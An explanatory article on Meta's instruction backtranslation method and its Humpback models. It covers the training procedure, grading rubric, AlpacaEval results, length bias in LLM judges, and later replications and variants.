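# Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation: Meta's Humpback Result

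## How does instruction backtranslation work?

Instruction backtranslation is a method for training a language model to follow instructions. Researchers at Meta introduced it in August 2023 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A model takes passages of ordinary web text and guesses, for each one, an instruction that the passage would answer well. Another model, trained from the same base model, grades these pairs of instructions and passages, and the researchers train on the pairs with the highest grades. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* and called the result Humpback. On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard for instruction following, Humpback beat the other LLaMA models trained without help from a stronger model.

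### The shortage of training pairs

A language model that has completed only its first round of training is called a base model. It predicts the next word of a text, and it learns to do so mostly from internet text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text from a random web page. In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text on a standard set of language tasks and did not stop at the right point.

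The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs an instruction with a good answer, and the model learns to produce the answer when given the instruction. These pairs are hard to get. At first, only people could write answers good enough to train on, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the work that Ouyang and colleagues describe, and the first stage alone used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations.

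By 2023 there was a cheaper way, distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. For *Alpaca* (2023), a group at Stanford's CRFM had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them. But distillation requires a stronger model to begin with. Li and colleagues criticize most of the fine-tuned LLaMA models of the time on these grounds, because distillation gives no recipe for building a strong model from scratch.

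### Backtranslation in machine translation

Translation researchers had faced a similar shortage. Translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations, which are much scarcer than text in a single widely used language. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million English-German pairs and 160 million German sentences without English translations. They used a German-to-English system to translate 3.6 million of the unpaired sentences, then trained their English-to-German system on both the new pairs and the original ones. Its scores rose by 2.8 to 3.4 points on BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

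This works because the machine-made half of each pair is the input. People had written the German output, so the system learned to produce natural German even when the English input was clumsy. The English still mattered. When Sennrich and colleagues paired the German sentences with an empty placeholder instead, a single system gained only 0.4 to 0.5 points. When they improved the system that wrote the English, the final translations got slightly better.

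Li and colleagues replaced the English with instructions and the German with answers. Their method assumes that some human-written web text would already serve as an excellent answer to some user's instruction, and that a model can work out what that instruction would be. The first assumption has no real counterpart in translation. Any German sentence has an English translation, but much of the web, such as menus, adverts and fragments of arguments, doesn't answer anything a user would ask. This is a large part of why the method needs a grading step, which the 2015 translation work did not use.

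### The procedure

The seed data are 3,200 pairs from Open Assistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, wrote competing replies as the assistant, and ranked one another's replies (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The Meta team took only opening exchanges in English, and only the replies that the volunteers had ranked first. These pairs count as human-written, although Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some contributors may have used automated tools.

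The unlabelled text comes from the English part of ClueWeb22, a collection of 10 billion web documents. The researchers cut pages into segments, each consisting of an HTML header and the text under it, and kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters. They removed segments with repetitive sentences, and those whose headers were empty or contained navigation text such as "advertisement" or "quick link". They then sampled 502,133 of the remaining segments.

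In the next step, self-augmentation, the researchers fine-tune LLaMA on the seed pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the instruction *x* from the answer *y*. This backward model, *p(x|y)* (the probability of an instruction given an answer), then generates one instruction for each web segment, producing 502,133 candidate pairs.

For self-curation, the team fine-tunes LLaMA on the same seed pairs again, this time in the normal order. The resulting seed model, M0, can follow instructions reasonably well, so the team can instruct it to grade the candidate pairs. It receives each pair with a written rubric and returns a score from 1 to 5. The pairs at or above a chosen threshold, plus the seed pairs, become the training data for the next model, M1. Since M1 should follow instructions better than M0, it should also grade better, so it grades the whole pool again. The team then trains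 the final model, M2, on the seed pairs and M1's selection. The second round changes which pairs are selected but leaves their instructions the same.

| Set | Pairs | Mean length of instruction (characters) | Mean length of answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 3,200 | 148 | 1,072 |
| All candidates | 502,133 | 352 | 1,722 |
| Candidates with a grade of 4 or higher | 195,043 | 206 | 1,985 |
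| Top set | 41,821 | 115 | 1,663 |

These are the counts after the second round of grading. Humpback trained on the seed data and the top set, about 45,000 pairs in all, so roughly one candidate in twelve was kept. The label of the top set suggests a grade of 5, but Li and colleagues also describe it as everything with a score of at least 4.5. The rubric defines only whole points, and they don't explain where the half points come from. Curation clearly brings instructions closer to the length of those in the seed data, as they report. They say the same of answers, but this holds only in the top set, and weakly. The larger set, with grades of 4 and up, has longer answers than the pool it came from.

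Humpback also tags its training data by source, a technique from machine translation. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a special token before every machine-written source sentence. They reasoned that such data carry both a useful signal and the translation system's biases, and that a model can better separate the two if the synthetic sentences are marked. Humpback uses plain English sentences as tags. Seed pairs carry "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." and web pairs carry "Answer with knowledge from web search." When the finished model answers a user, it gets both sentences joined together. That combination was not used in training, but it did best in the team's tests.

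### What earns a high grade

The rubric determines what kind of web text the model imitates. It describes five grades for judging whether an answer is a good example of how an AI assistant should respond.

- **1:** The answer has gaps, is vague or controversial, strays from the topic, or does not quite match the request. The examples of this are quite specific: a numbered list that does not start at the beginning, an opening sentence that repeats the question, promotional text, leftover navigation, a reply that looks like it came from a forum.
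- **2:** The answer covers most of the request without addressing it directly. It might give a general method where the user wanted the exact solution.
- **3:** The answer is helpful, complete and self-contained, but somebody other than an AI assistant seems to be speaking. It looks like an excerpt from a blog, a web page or a page of search results, with personal opinions or a mention of the comments section.
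- **4:** The answer takes an AI assistant's perspective. It is clear, comprehensive and well organised, has a helpful tone, and leaves minor room for improvement, for instance by being more concise.
- **5:** The answer is perfect. It looks as though somebody wrote it on purpose for this request, without an irrelevant sentence, and it shows expert knowledge and is engaging to read.

The grading model has to give a brief reasoning first and put the score on the last line.

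A pair needs at least a 4 to have any chance of selection, and the difference between a 3 and a 4 is mostly voice. A grade-3 answer does everything the user asked but sounds like a person on the web. Taken literally, the rubric would exclude nearly the whole pool, which consists of web pages. In practice, the grader favors web text that happens to sound like an assistant, which tends to be impersonal, orderly and focused on its subject. A beekeeper's first-hand account of thirty years with hives would get a 3 at best, however good the advice. It might even get a 1, because the rubric also mentions personal experience under that grade, but this wouldn't affect selection because both grades are too low.

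None of the five grade descriptions includes factual accuracy. The closest is grade 5, which requires expert knowledge. The grader is given only the instruction and the passage, so it can check claims only against what it learned in training.

### One passage from start to finish

Li and colleagues include a passage about diamond cuts that makes the steps easy to follow. It begins with the round old European cut, the favourite for engagement rings in the Art Deco era. The Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts follow, each under its own heading and with some history, such as Joseph Asscher's invention of 1902 and Cartier's revival of the baguette in 1912. The passage is a little over 1,100 characters long, well within the length limits.

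Given this passage, the backward model generated the instruction: "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." That is a sensible guess at a request the passage could answer. The pair would then go to M0 for grading. The paper gives no score for it, but it should score well under the rubric because the passage is impersonal, on topic and not promotional. The match is imperfect, since the instruction asks for a list and the longest paragraph in the passage explains how an Asscher cut differs from a square emerald cut. The passage also dates the standardisation of the emerald cut to the 1940s, which is late for Art Deco. If the pair survives both rounds, the final model trains on it with the web-search sentence attached, and learns to answer similar requests with similar text.

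A second example in the paper worked less well. The passage is publicity in which a business called Inclusive Sports Coaching explains its programmes of 8 or 12 sessions. The backward model generated an instruction from a user who owns the business and wants to know what to include in materials for parents. The instruction is ingenious, but it asks for advice on writing a leaflet, and the passage is the leaflet itself. The rubric assigns promotional text a grade of 1, so a grader that applied it properly would drop the pair.

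### Differences from Self-Instruct and LongForm

Self-Instruct, the recipe that Alpaca adapted, also had a model produce its own training data. Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote the answers. They used simple rules to remove near-duplicates and obviously broken items, which left about 52,000 instructions. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Instruction backtranslation takes the answers, the weaker part of this data, from text written by people, although a web page can also be wrong or fail to address what the instruction asks.

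*LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) is much closer. It took 10,000 passages from a web corpus and 5,000 from Wikipedia and used a model to write an instruction for each. The basic prompt gave the model the passage and asked what kind of instruction it could be the answer to. Li and colleagues name two differences. First, LongForm distilled its instructions from text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, while Humpback's backward model was trained on 3,200 seed pairs. Second, LongForm had no step for grading how well each finished instruction and passage fit together, though it did select passages beforehand, keeping web pages with at least three upvotes on Reddit and then picking for variety.

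The grading step looks like the larger of the two changes. LongForm took only a short instruction from the stronger model, and its answers, like Humpback's, were human text. LongForm appeared in April 2023, four months before the Meta paper, and Timo Schick is an author of both. The Meta paper describes LongForm as concurrent work. In a later version of the LongForm paper, Köksal and colleagues count the Meta method among the extensions of theirs.

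### What "self" covers

The Meta team classifies its method as self-alignment, which means using a model's own outputs or judgements to train it towards desired behaviour, in this case following instructions well. The team did not deliberately include examples of handling harmful requests in the seed data or the web data. Other self-alignment work relied less on human-written text. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), for example, the base model generates the instructions, topic by topic, in an extension of Self-Instruct.

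Instruction backtranslation uses three separate fine-tunings of LLaMA to write instructions and grade the instruction-answer pairs. The backward model writes the instructions, and M0 and then M1 grade the pairs. People did the rest of the work. Volunteers wrote and ranked the seed pairs used to train both the backward model and M0. The researchers wrote the grading rubric, designed the filters and set the score threshold. Web users wrote the answers, which make up most of the text Humpback was trained on. In the highest-scoring set, instructions average 115 characters and answers 1,663, so model-written instructions make up about a fifteenth of the text.

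## What did the experiments show, and how far can the AlpacaEval result be trusted?

Li and colleagues tested Humpback mainly on AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers built as a cheap substitute for asking people to compare answers. In the 2023 version, the model under test answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with text-davinci-003's answer to the same prompt. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer, so text-davinci-003 would score 50. AlpacaEval's documentation gives a standard error of 1.6 points for a model that wins about 70% of the time, so a gap of two or three points between models may be due to chance, but a gap of ten almost certainly isn't.

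### The leaderboard scores

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

| Model | Type | Training examples | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback 33B | Non-distilled | 45,000 | 79.84 |
| OASST RLHF 33B | Non-distilled | 161,000 | 66.52 |
| Guanaco 33B | Non-distilled | 9,000 | 65.96 |
| Humpback 65B | Non-distilled | 45,000 | 83.71 |
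| Guanaco 65B | Non-distilled | 9,000 | 71.80 |
| LIMA 65B | Non-distilled | 1,000 | 62.70 |
| Humpback 70B (Llama 2) | Non-distilled | 45,000 | 87.94 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Non-distilled | 5.7 million | 92.66 |
| Vicuna 33B | Distilled | 140,000 | 88.99 |
| WizardLM 13B | Distilled | 190,000 | 86.32 |

Among non-distilled models built on the original LLaMA, Humpback led by about 12 points or more at both sizes. The most informative comparisons are with Guanaco and OASST. Both were trained on Open Assistant conversations, the source of Humpback's seed data, and used more of them than Humpback's 3,200 pairs. The web data is therefore the most likely explanation for Humpback's lead over them.

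Li and colleagues conclude that their models outperform all other non-distilled models, but their own results contradict this. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which they also list as non-distilled, scored 92.66 on AlpacaEval, while Humpback scored 87.94 with the same 70B base model. Llama 2 Chat had 1.4 million annotated examples, so Humpback came fairly close with very little human data. But Humpback ranked first only among non-distilled models built on the first LLaMA.

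Two much smaller distilled models, Vicuna 33B and WizardLM 13B, also beat Humpback 65B. Their scores may be inflated, since GPT-4 was the judge and, according to the AlpacaEval documentation, may favor models fine-tuned on its own outputs. This bias would not explain Humpback's lead over Guanaco, OASST or LIMA, which were not trained on such outputs.

On AlpacaEval, the first version of Anthropic's Claude scored 88.39, slightly ahead of even the 70B Humpback. Humpback beat Claude only in a separate comparison by human raters, although The Decoder reported that it beat Claude "in instruction-following benchmarks".

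### Seed data and web data

Li and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data to find out which parts of the method mattered. Adding more web pairs that had not gone through self-curation did not improve the model, and without seed data it sometimes made the model worse. The model improved steadily as the team added more curated pairs.

Training on curated web pairs alone did no better than training on seed data alone. The large gain came from training on both. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed data resemble the replies an assistant should give, while the web data add variety. This seems plausible, and it means that the method supplements a small set of human demonstrations but doesn't replace it.

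The sentences that mark each pair's source may also have helped. The win rate was 66.47% when the model was trained with them and had both in its prompt at test time, compared with 59.96% when they weren't used at all. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so this difference is less certain than the effect of curation.

The team also found 41 prompts, out of 251, on which the model with added web data beat text-davinci-003 and the seed model did not. Thirty of these asked for information or advice, and only three involved reasoning. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers the web data made worse.

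### How much does more data help?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA on several datasets, in amounts from 100 to 51,200 examples where the dataset was large enough. They then fitted a line to the win rates:

*w = α log N + C*

Here *w* is the win rate, *N* is the number of examples and *C* is a constant. The coefficient α measures how quickly the win rate rises as the dataset grows. Doubling the data adds α log 2 to the win rate, whatever the starting size. The gain in points depends on the base of the logarithm, which Li and colleagues do not state.

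| Dataset | α | Gain from doubling if base 10 (points) | Gain from doubling if natural log (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 6.95 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| WizardLM | 5.69 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Open Assistant | 4.43 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| LIMA | 2.86 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Whatever the base of the logarithm, each doubling of Humpback's data helped about 1.6 times as much as a doubling of Open Assistant's. But α measures only how fast quality improves as data is added, so a dataset of excellent examples could start high and have a low α because it left little room for improvement. The LIMA figure is also weak evidence, because LIMA has only 1,000 examples and the researchers' smallest test sizes were 100 and 800.

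For the LIMA paper, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". As Li and colleagues describe it, a few thousand high-quality examples are enough to make a base model follow instructions. In the Humpback paper, which Zhou also co-wrote, both the 7B and the 65B model were still improving at 40,000 curated examples, in contrast to that hypothesis.

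This is good evidence that a few thousand examples do not give the highest possible win rate, but weaker evidence about what the model learns from the later examples. If it mainly learned to write longer answers in a more assistant-like voice, GPT-4 might rate those answers higher too, and a modified form of the hypothesis would still hold.

### Knowledge, arithmetic and safety

Multiple-choice tests give some idea of whether Humpback also had more knowledge. On MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, LLaMA 65B scored 54.8% and Humpback 65B scored 59.0% when the prompt contained only the question. With five solved examples added to the prompt, the original LLaMA reached 63.4%. The base model evidently had the knowledge already, and fine-tuning probably made it easier to draw out, which fits the LIMA hypothesis rather well.

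Results on other tests were mixed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the 65B model rose from 56.0% to 73.0%. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it fell from 82.8% to 78.9%. Li and colleagues list OpenBookQA, another science test, among the improvements, but only the 65B model improved on it, while the 33B model fell from 58.6% to 46.4%.

The paper's example of better mathematical reasoning contains a wrong answer. The models were asked for Jeff's average speed when he jogs twice around a 3-mile course, taking 20 minutes the first time and 25 the second. He covers 6 miles in 45 minutes, so the answer is 8 miles per hour. The seed model counted only one lap and answered 4. The model with added web data used a better method, correctly counting 6 miles and 45 minutes, but it answered 13.33 miles per hour, which is further from the correct speed than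 the seed model's answer.

Li and colleagues also checked whether web text had made the model more biased. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model recognizes biased statements, average accuracy rose from 50.0% to 60.3%, but accuracy on gender fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. They point out that recognizing bias does not make a model less likely to produce it.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" tested safety on only 30 sensitive prompts. Humpback tended to answer cautiously or refuse. When a bullied student asked for help with revenge, for example, it suggested telling an adult and keeping a record of incidents. A test this small can reveal a gross failure but not much more, since a model that gave a harmful answer to one such prompt in ten would still have about a 4% chance of getting through all 30 without one. Answers also tended to be safer when the prompt contained only the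 sentence that tags seed data. The win rate in that setting was 62.69%, about four points lower than with both sentences, so the safest setting may not be the one that scores best.

### Longer answers

Humpback may have scored higher simply because of length. Its curated web answers are on average about 55% longer than the seed answers, and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time and human annotators 64%. Always picking the longer answer matched the annotators' majority choice in 62.2% of cases. GPT-4 matched the majority in 69.2%, and a single annotator agreed with the others in 65.7%.

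One example from Li and colleagues shows why length is hard to judge. When asked for good science-fiction books, the seed model listed ten titles with their authors, while the model trained with added web data listed ten with a sentence on the plot of each. Many people would find the second list more useful, but readers cannot tell from a win rate whether the extra length in a model's answers is useful detail or padding.

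Humpback's rivals did not necessarily write short answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Guanaco 13B, which was trained on Open Assistant data, averaged 1,774 characters on a later version of the benchmark. The length of the answers a model is trained on only roughly predicts the length of the answers it writes.

Dubois and colleagues measured how much the length of answers could change the scores. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers, so its win rate without special instructions was 50% by definition. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

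Their correction uses a logistic regression, a standard way to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the answers and the instruction's difficulty. The length term levels off, so each extra character counts for less as the gap grows. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long.

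With this correction, the same three GPT-4 Turbo settings ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between answers from two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

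### Humpback on AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the reference model. Scores fell sharply because GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than the previous reference model, text-davinci-003. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 2 Chat 70B at 13.87%, Vicuna 33B at 12.71%, Humpback 70B at 10.12% and Guanaco 65B at 6.86%, the same order as on the original leaderboard. Humpback's lead over Guanaco therefore does not depend on the old reference model, but part of it may come from the base model, since Humpback 70B was built on Llama 2 and Guanaco was not.

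Those win rates are not corrected for length. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* includes a July 2024 table with corrected scores for two models that scored close to Humpback, but not for Humpback itself. Correction raised Llama 2 Chat 70B from 13.9% to 14.7% and Vicuna 33B from 12.7% to 17.6%, which reversed their order. Because correction can easily reorder models with such close scores, Humpback's uncorrected 10.12% is a poor guide to how it would rank against those two.

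### What the human raters add

Li and colleagues also had people compare answers. They chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Applicants were tested on ten pairs of answers on which four of the team's researchers had all agreed. Those who passed matched the researchers more than 85% of the time and gave sensible reasons. In the main comparison, raters saw two answers in random order and could call either one significantly better, or neither. They preferred Humpback to LIMA 65B, Guanaco 65B, Falcon-Instruct 40B, text-davinci-003 and Claude. Their preferences were roughly consistent with GPT-4's.

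This makes it unlikely that Humpback's lead over Guanaco and LIMA was a quirk of GPT-4. Length may still have contributed, because people favor longer answers almost as often as GPT-4 does. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking in Chatbot Arena, where people do the voting.

The prompts were not very independent either. The team's combined test set of 1,130 prompts includes the five collections that make up AlpacaEval's 805, so about seven in ten prompts were the same. The screening also favored raters who shared the researchers' taste. Raters had to say which answer satisfied their need, which is a different task from checking whether it was true, and the AlpacaEval documentation notes that crowd workers often put style before factual accuracy. A rater could easily prefer the jogging solution because it was clearly laid out,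 without noticing that the speed was wrong.

### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

The original AlpacaEval leaderboard soon stopped being useful for comparing strong models. In September 2023, a month after the Humpback paper, Xwin-LM announced in *Xwin LM 70B V0.1* that its 7B model had reached 87.82%, level with the 70B Humpback. Its 70B model scored higher than GPT-4.

Researchers were still using AlpacaEval 2.0 in 2025 and 2026. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls it a leading benchmark and reports only the length-controlled score. *AlphaPO* (2025) gives win rates without length control of 37% to 48% for fine-tuned versions of the 8B Llama 3, compared with 10.12% for Humpback 70B. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports scores with and without length control and names length bias as a key concern.

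The official AlpacaEval leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024, and Klu described it as stale in October 2026. Its developers had always advised against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. The highest entry, at 86.46% after length correction, is a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. Its creators designed it to show how easy the benchmark is to game.

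## Did the method hold up when others repeated and changed it?

A follow-up by Meta and the University of Washington matched Humpback's AlpacaEval score with different web text. Outside teams that rebuilt Humpback with smaller models got much lower scores, in one case lower than training on the seed data alone. Many later versions of the method have a model rewrite the web text before training on it.

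### Back-and-forth translation

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication, but it isn't independent, since Xian Li, Jason Weston and Luke Zettlemoyer worked on both papers. The team replaced ClueWeb22, which requires paid access, with cleaned web pages from Dolma, an open corpus. They used the 70B Llama 2 as the base model and left the seed data and procedure much the same. They kept the pairs with a grade of 5, about 14% of the pool.

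They then added a new step, in which they gave Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's finished assistant, each instruction with its web passage and told it to turn the passage into a better answer. They asked it to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts. The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003 for the 70B Llama 2 after training on each dataset.

| Data added to the seed pairs | Pairs | Win rate (%) |
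|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb, filtered (Humpback's data) | 41,800 | 88.18 |
| Dolma, filtered | 51,200 | 87.42 |
| Dolma, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.52 |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.74 |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.22 |
| Dolma, filtered, with distilled answers | 25,600 | 87.58 |

At win rates near 90%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on ClueWeb. Rewriting the filtered answers added 4.3 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

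Rewriting alone also beat filtering alone by 3.1 points. In the original experiments, web pairs did not help without filtering. Here, once a model had rewritten the answers, filtering added only 1.2 points. Filtering seems essential only when the model trains on unrewritten web text.

One of the paper's examples shows why. The backward model had generated a question about when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it made recordings there. The web page contained the answer (November 1990, two recordings) below a note congratulating a different conductor on an award. The grader gave this pair a 1, so the filter would have discarded it, but the rewriting model moved the answer to the top.

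But Llama-2-70B-chat had already learned from more than a million human annotations, so the method no longer relies only on a base model and the seed data. When Nguyen and colleagues had the seed-trained model do the rewriting instead, win rates were lower.

They also tested whether rewriting was just distillation. Llama-2-70B-chat answered the same 25,600 instructions without seeing the web passages. A model trained on those answers scored 87.58, while one trained on the rewritten answers scored 90.22. In the orchestra example, the model without the web page dated the tour to 1971 and described a Grammy-winning recording that the page doesn't mention. Rewriting can introduce errors too. One passage was a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewritten version added invented quotations from the heads of both companies, despite the instruction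 not to add new facts.

The advantage over distillation nearly disappears in the paper's length-controlled results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the rewritten answers led to a score of 17.90% and the distilled answers to 17.80%. With Claude 3 Opus, the scores were 17.55% and 17.50%. Nguyen and colleagues consider the gaps on this version of the benchmark too small to be significant.

Rewriting also didn't help on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. The 70B model scored 61.4% with filtered and rewritten Dolma data and 63.3% with Humpback's data. Rewriting probably improved the presentation of the model's answers more than its knowledge.

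To compare the instructions alone, the team also had Llama-2-70B-chat answer 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets, then trained a 7B model on each set of answers. The backtranslated instructions produced better models than those from Alpaca or Self-Instruct, but worse models than those from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT. ShareGPT's instructions were longer, but they still produced better models after the team removed the longest ones so that the average lengths matched.

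### Attempts to rebuild Humpback

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *DoG-Instruct*, wanted to compare their dataset with Humpback's, but Meta had not released Humpback's dataset. In August 2024, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, still described Humpback as not open source. Both teams relied on reconstructions.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared an unofficial Humpback dataset of 18,000 pairs with their own 12,400 pairs. A 7B Llama 2 won 41.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when trained on the Humpback data and 53.1% when trained on theirs. Length may explain some of the gap, because their model's answers averaged 1,149 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Humpback version's averaged 755. Their method is also partly distillation, because they taught Llama 2 to turn a document into an instruction and an answer by fine-tuning it on about 3,300 examples made with GPT-4.

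They then checked 50 pairs from each dataset by hand. In the rebuilt Humpback data, only 48% of the answers followed their instructions, compared with 96% in DoG-Instruct. In both datasets, 12% of the pairs contained factual errors, compared with 22% in a dataset where GPT-4 had answered Alpaca's instructions. With samples this small, that difference is only five pairs. The web text's main weakness was that it often didn't answer the question, a problem self-curation should catch.

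Self-curation barely worked in the unofficial version, whose public code uses the 7B Llama 2 for every step. The seed model gave no readable grade for 45% to 67% of the pairs, depending on how strictly the code parsed its replies. Adding the pairs graded 5 to the seed data lowered the win rate, as judged by ChatGPT, from 32.3% to 23.4%.

Chen, Guan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they applied Humpback's exact grading prompt to 32,000 passages from C4, another web corpus, using the 7B LLaMA. In the first round, about half the passages got a 5 and the rest a 4. In the second, almost everything got a 5. Because the grader rejected almost nothing, they did not evaluate a separate Humpback model and instead reused the 49.19% score from an earlier experiment with 8,000 ungraded passages. The seed data alone had given 61.70%.

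This is a weak test of the full method, partly because simple rules had already selected the passages and left the grader less to reject. But it shows that raw web text can do harm when the grading fails. Chen, Guan and colleagues suggest that Meta may have used a larger model for grading, or that ClueWeb's text was better.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the size of the grader matters. They trained a 7B Llama 2 on 3,200 pairs from each of several corpora, using much larger models to write the instructions and grade the pairs. The win rate was 66.83% with C4 and 68.04% with ClueWeb, a difference well within the margin of error. So C4 seems good enough, and a 7B model is probably too weak to curate its own training data this way.

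REInstruct's own method also rewrites the passages, and it reached a win rate of 65.41%. Chen, Guan and colleagues list it as non-distilled, although ChatGPT wrote the 4,000 examples used to train their rewriting model. When the model trained on the seed data did the rewriting instead, the win rate was 56.63%, again lower than with the seed data alone.

A Chinese version, *Kun*, named after Humpback, does keep the rewriting within one family of models. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 6B Yi model on 26,000 hand-annotated pairs, about eight times as many as Humpback had. The fine-tuned model grades only the instruction and then refines the answer. When the team graded both together, they discarded good passages because the backward model had written poor instructions for them.

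Human raters preferred the resulting model to models trained on other Chinese datasets. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a Chinese Humpback, so the effect of their changes is unclear. The choice of web text mattered. Annotators rated 86% of the answers from one corpus excellent, but 43% of those from another.

### Dropping the seed data

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, tried to do without seed data altogether. They split raw text into paragraphs and treat any paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer. A model rewrites each one into a clean question or a clean answer. Two copies of the 8B Llama 3.1 then train each other in four steps:

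1. The forward model writes an answer to each question.
2. The backward model learns to recover the original question from that answer.
3. The backward model writes a question for each answer passage.
4. The forward model learns to recover the original passage from that question.

The fourth step uses the same kind of training pair as Humpback. It minimises the average of

*−log p(a | q̂)*

where *a* is the passage and *q̂* the generated question. The difference lies in how the backward model learns its task. Humpback's backward model learns from human-written pairs, while this one learns from real questions with machine-written answers. An optional filter removes the 5% of pairs that the models reconstruct worst.

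On text from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, this method averaged 51.07% across four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best version of seed-based backtranslation averaged 49.63%, and the untrained base model averaged 47.13%. On Open Assistant conversations, the new method averaged 51.98% and backtranslation averaged 50.75%.

These baselines were weaker than Humpback. Shen and colleagues describe them as fine-tuned on backtranslated pairs, with no self-curation step. GPT-4o mini had also supplied the missing halves of the WikiHow seed pairs, so the seed data was not fully human-written. The results therefore suggest that the two-model loop is better than plain backtranslation, but they do not show whether it would beat the full Humpback method.

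It is also unclear how much the loop relies on outside help, because Shen and colleagues don't name the model that did the initial rewriting. A base model would probably struggle with that task. If they used an instruction-tuned model, the loop relied indirectly on the human demonstrations used to train it.

They also give an example of backtranslation failing. One answer in their data listed animals, each followed by "Two Legs" or "Four Legs". The original instruction had asked for each animal to be classified, but the backtranslation model guessed "Write a program that prints the number of legs of a given animal." An answer often fits several requests, and a short list gives few clues about which one the user made.

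### What later projects kept

Projects from 2025 and 2026 still start from web documents, but they keep different parts of Humpback's method. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) still has a model guess an instruction from a web page. A model then writes its own answer to that instruction and revises it using the page. Because the human text is now a reference rather than the answer itself, the method loses Humpback's main safeguard against training on a model's own writing.

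*HSS-Synth* (2026), which makes training data for the humanities and social sciences, keeps the guessed instruction and a checking step. Its instructions vary with each document's assigned attributes, such as a persona. To check a pair, a language model answers the instruction, and a checker compares that answer with the document. The pair is kept only if the main points agree and the instruction covers the essential information without referring to the document.

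Humpback's rubric gives low grades to answers that don't match the request, so the paper's claim that earlier work overlooked poor matches between question and document is unfair to Humpback. The new check is more concrete than a grade from 1 to 5, but it may have a drawback, because a model that can already reproduce a document's main points from the question alone may learn little from that document.

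The largest project, *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), replaces the guessed instructions with ones based on real queries. It turns queries from chat logs, search engines and forums into about 18 million templates with blanks, such as a request for free apps that convert a file from one format to another. A search system matches each document with suitable templates. A small model then fills in the blanks from the document and picks out an answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document.

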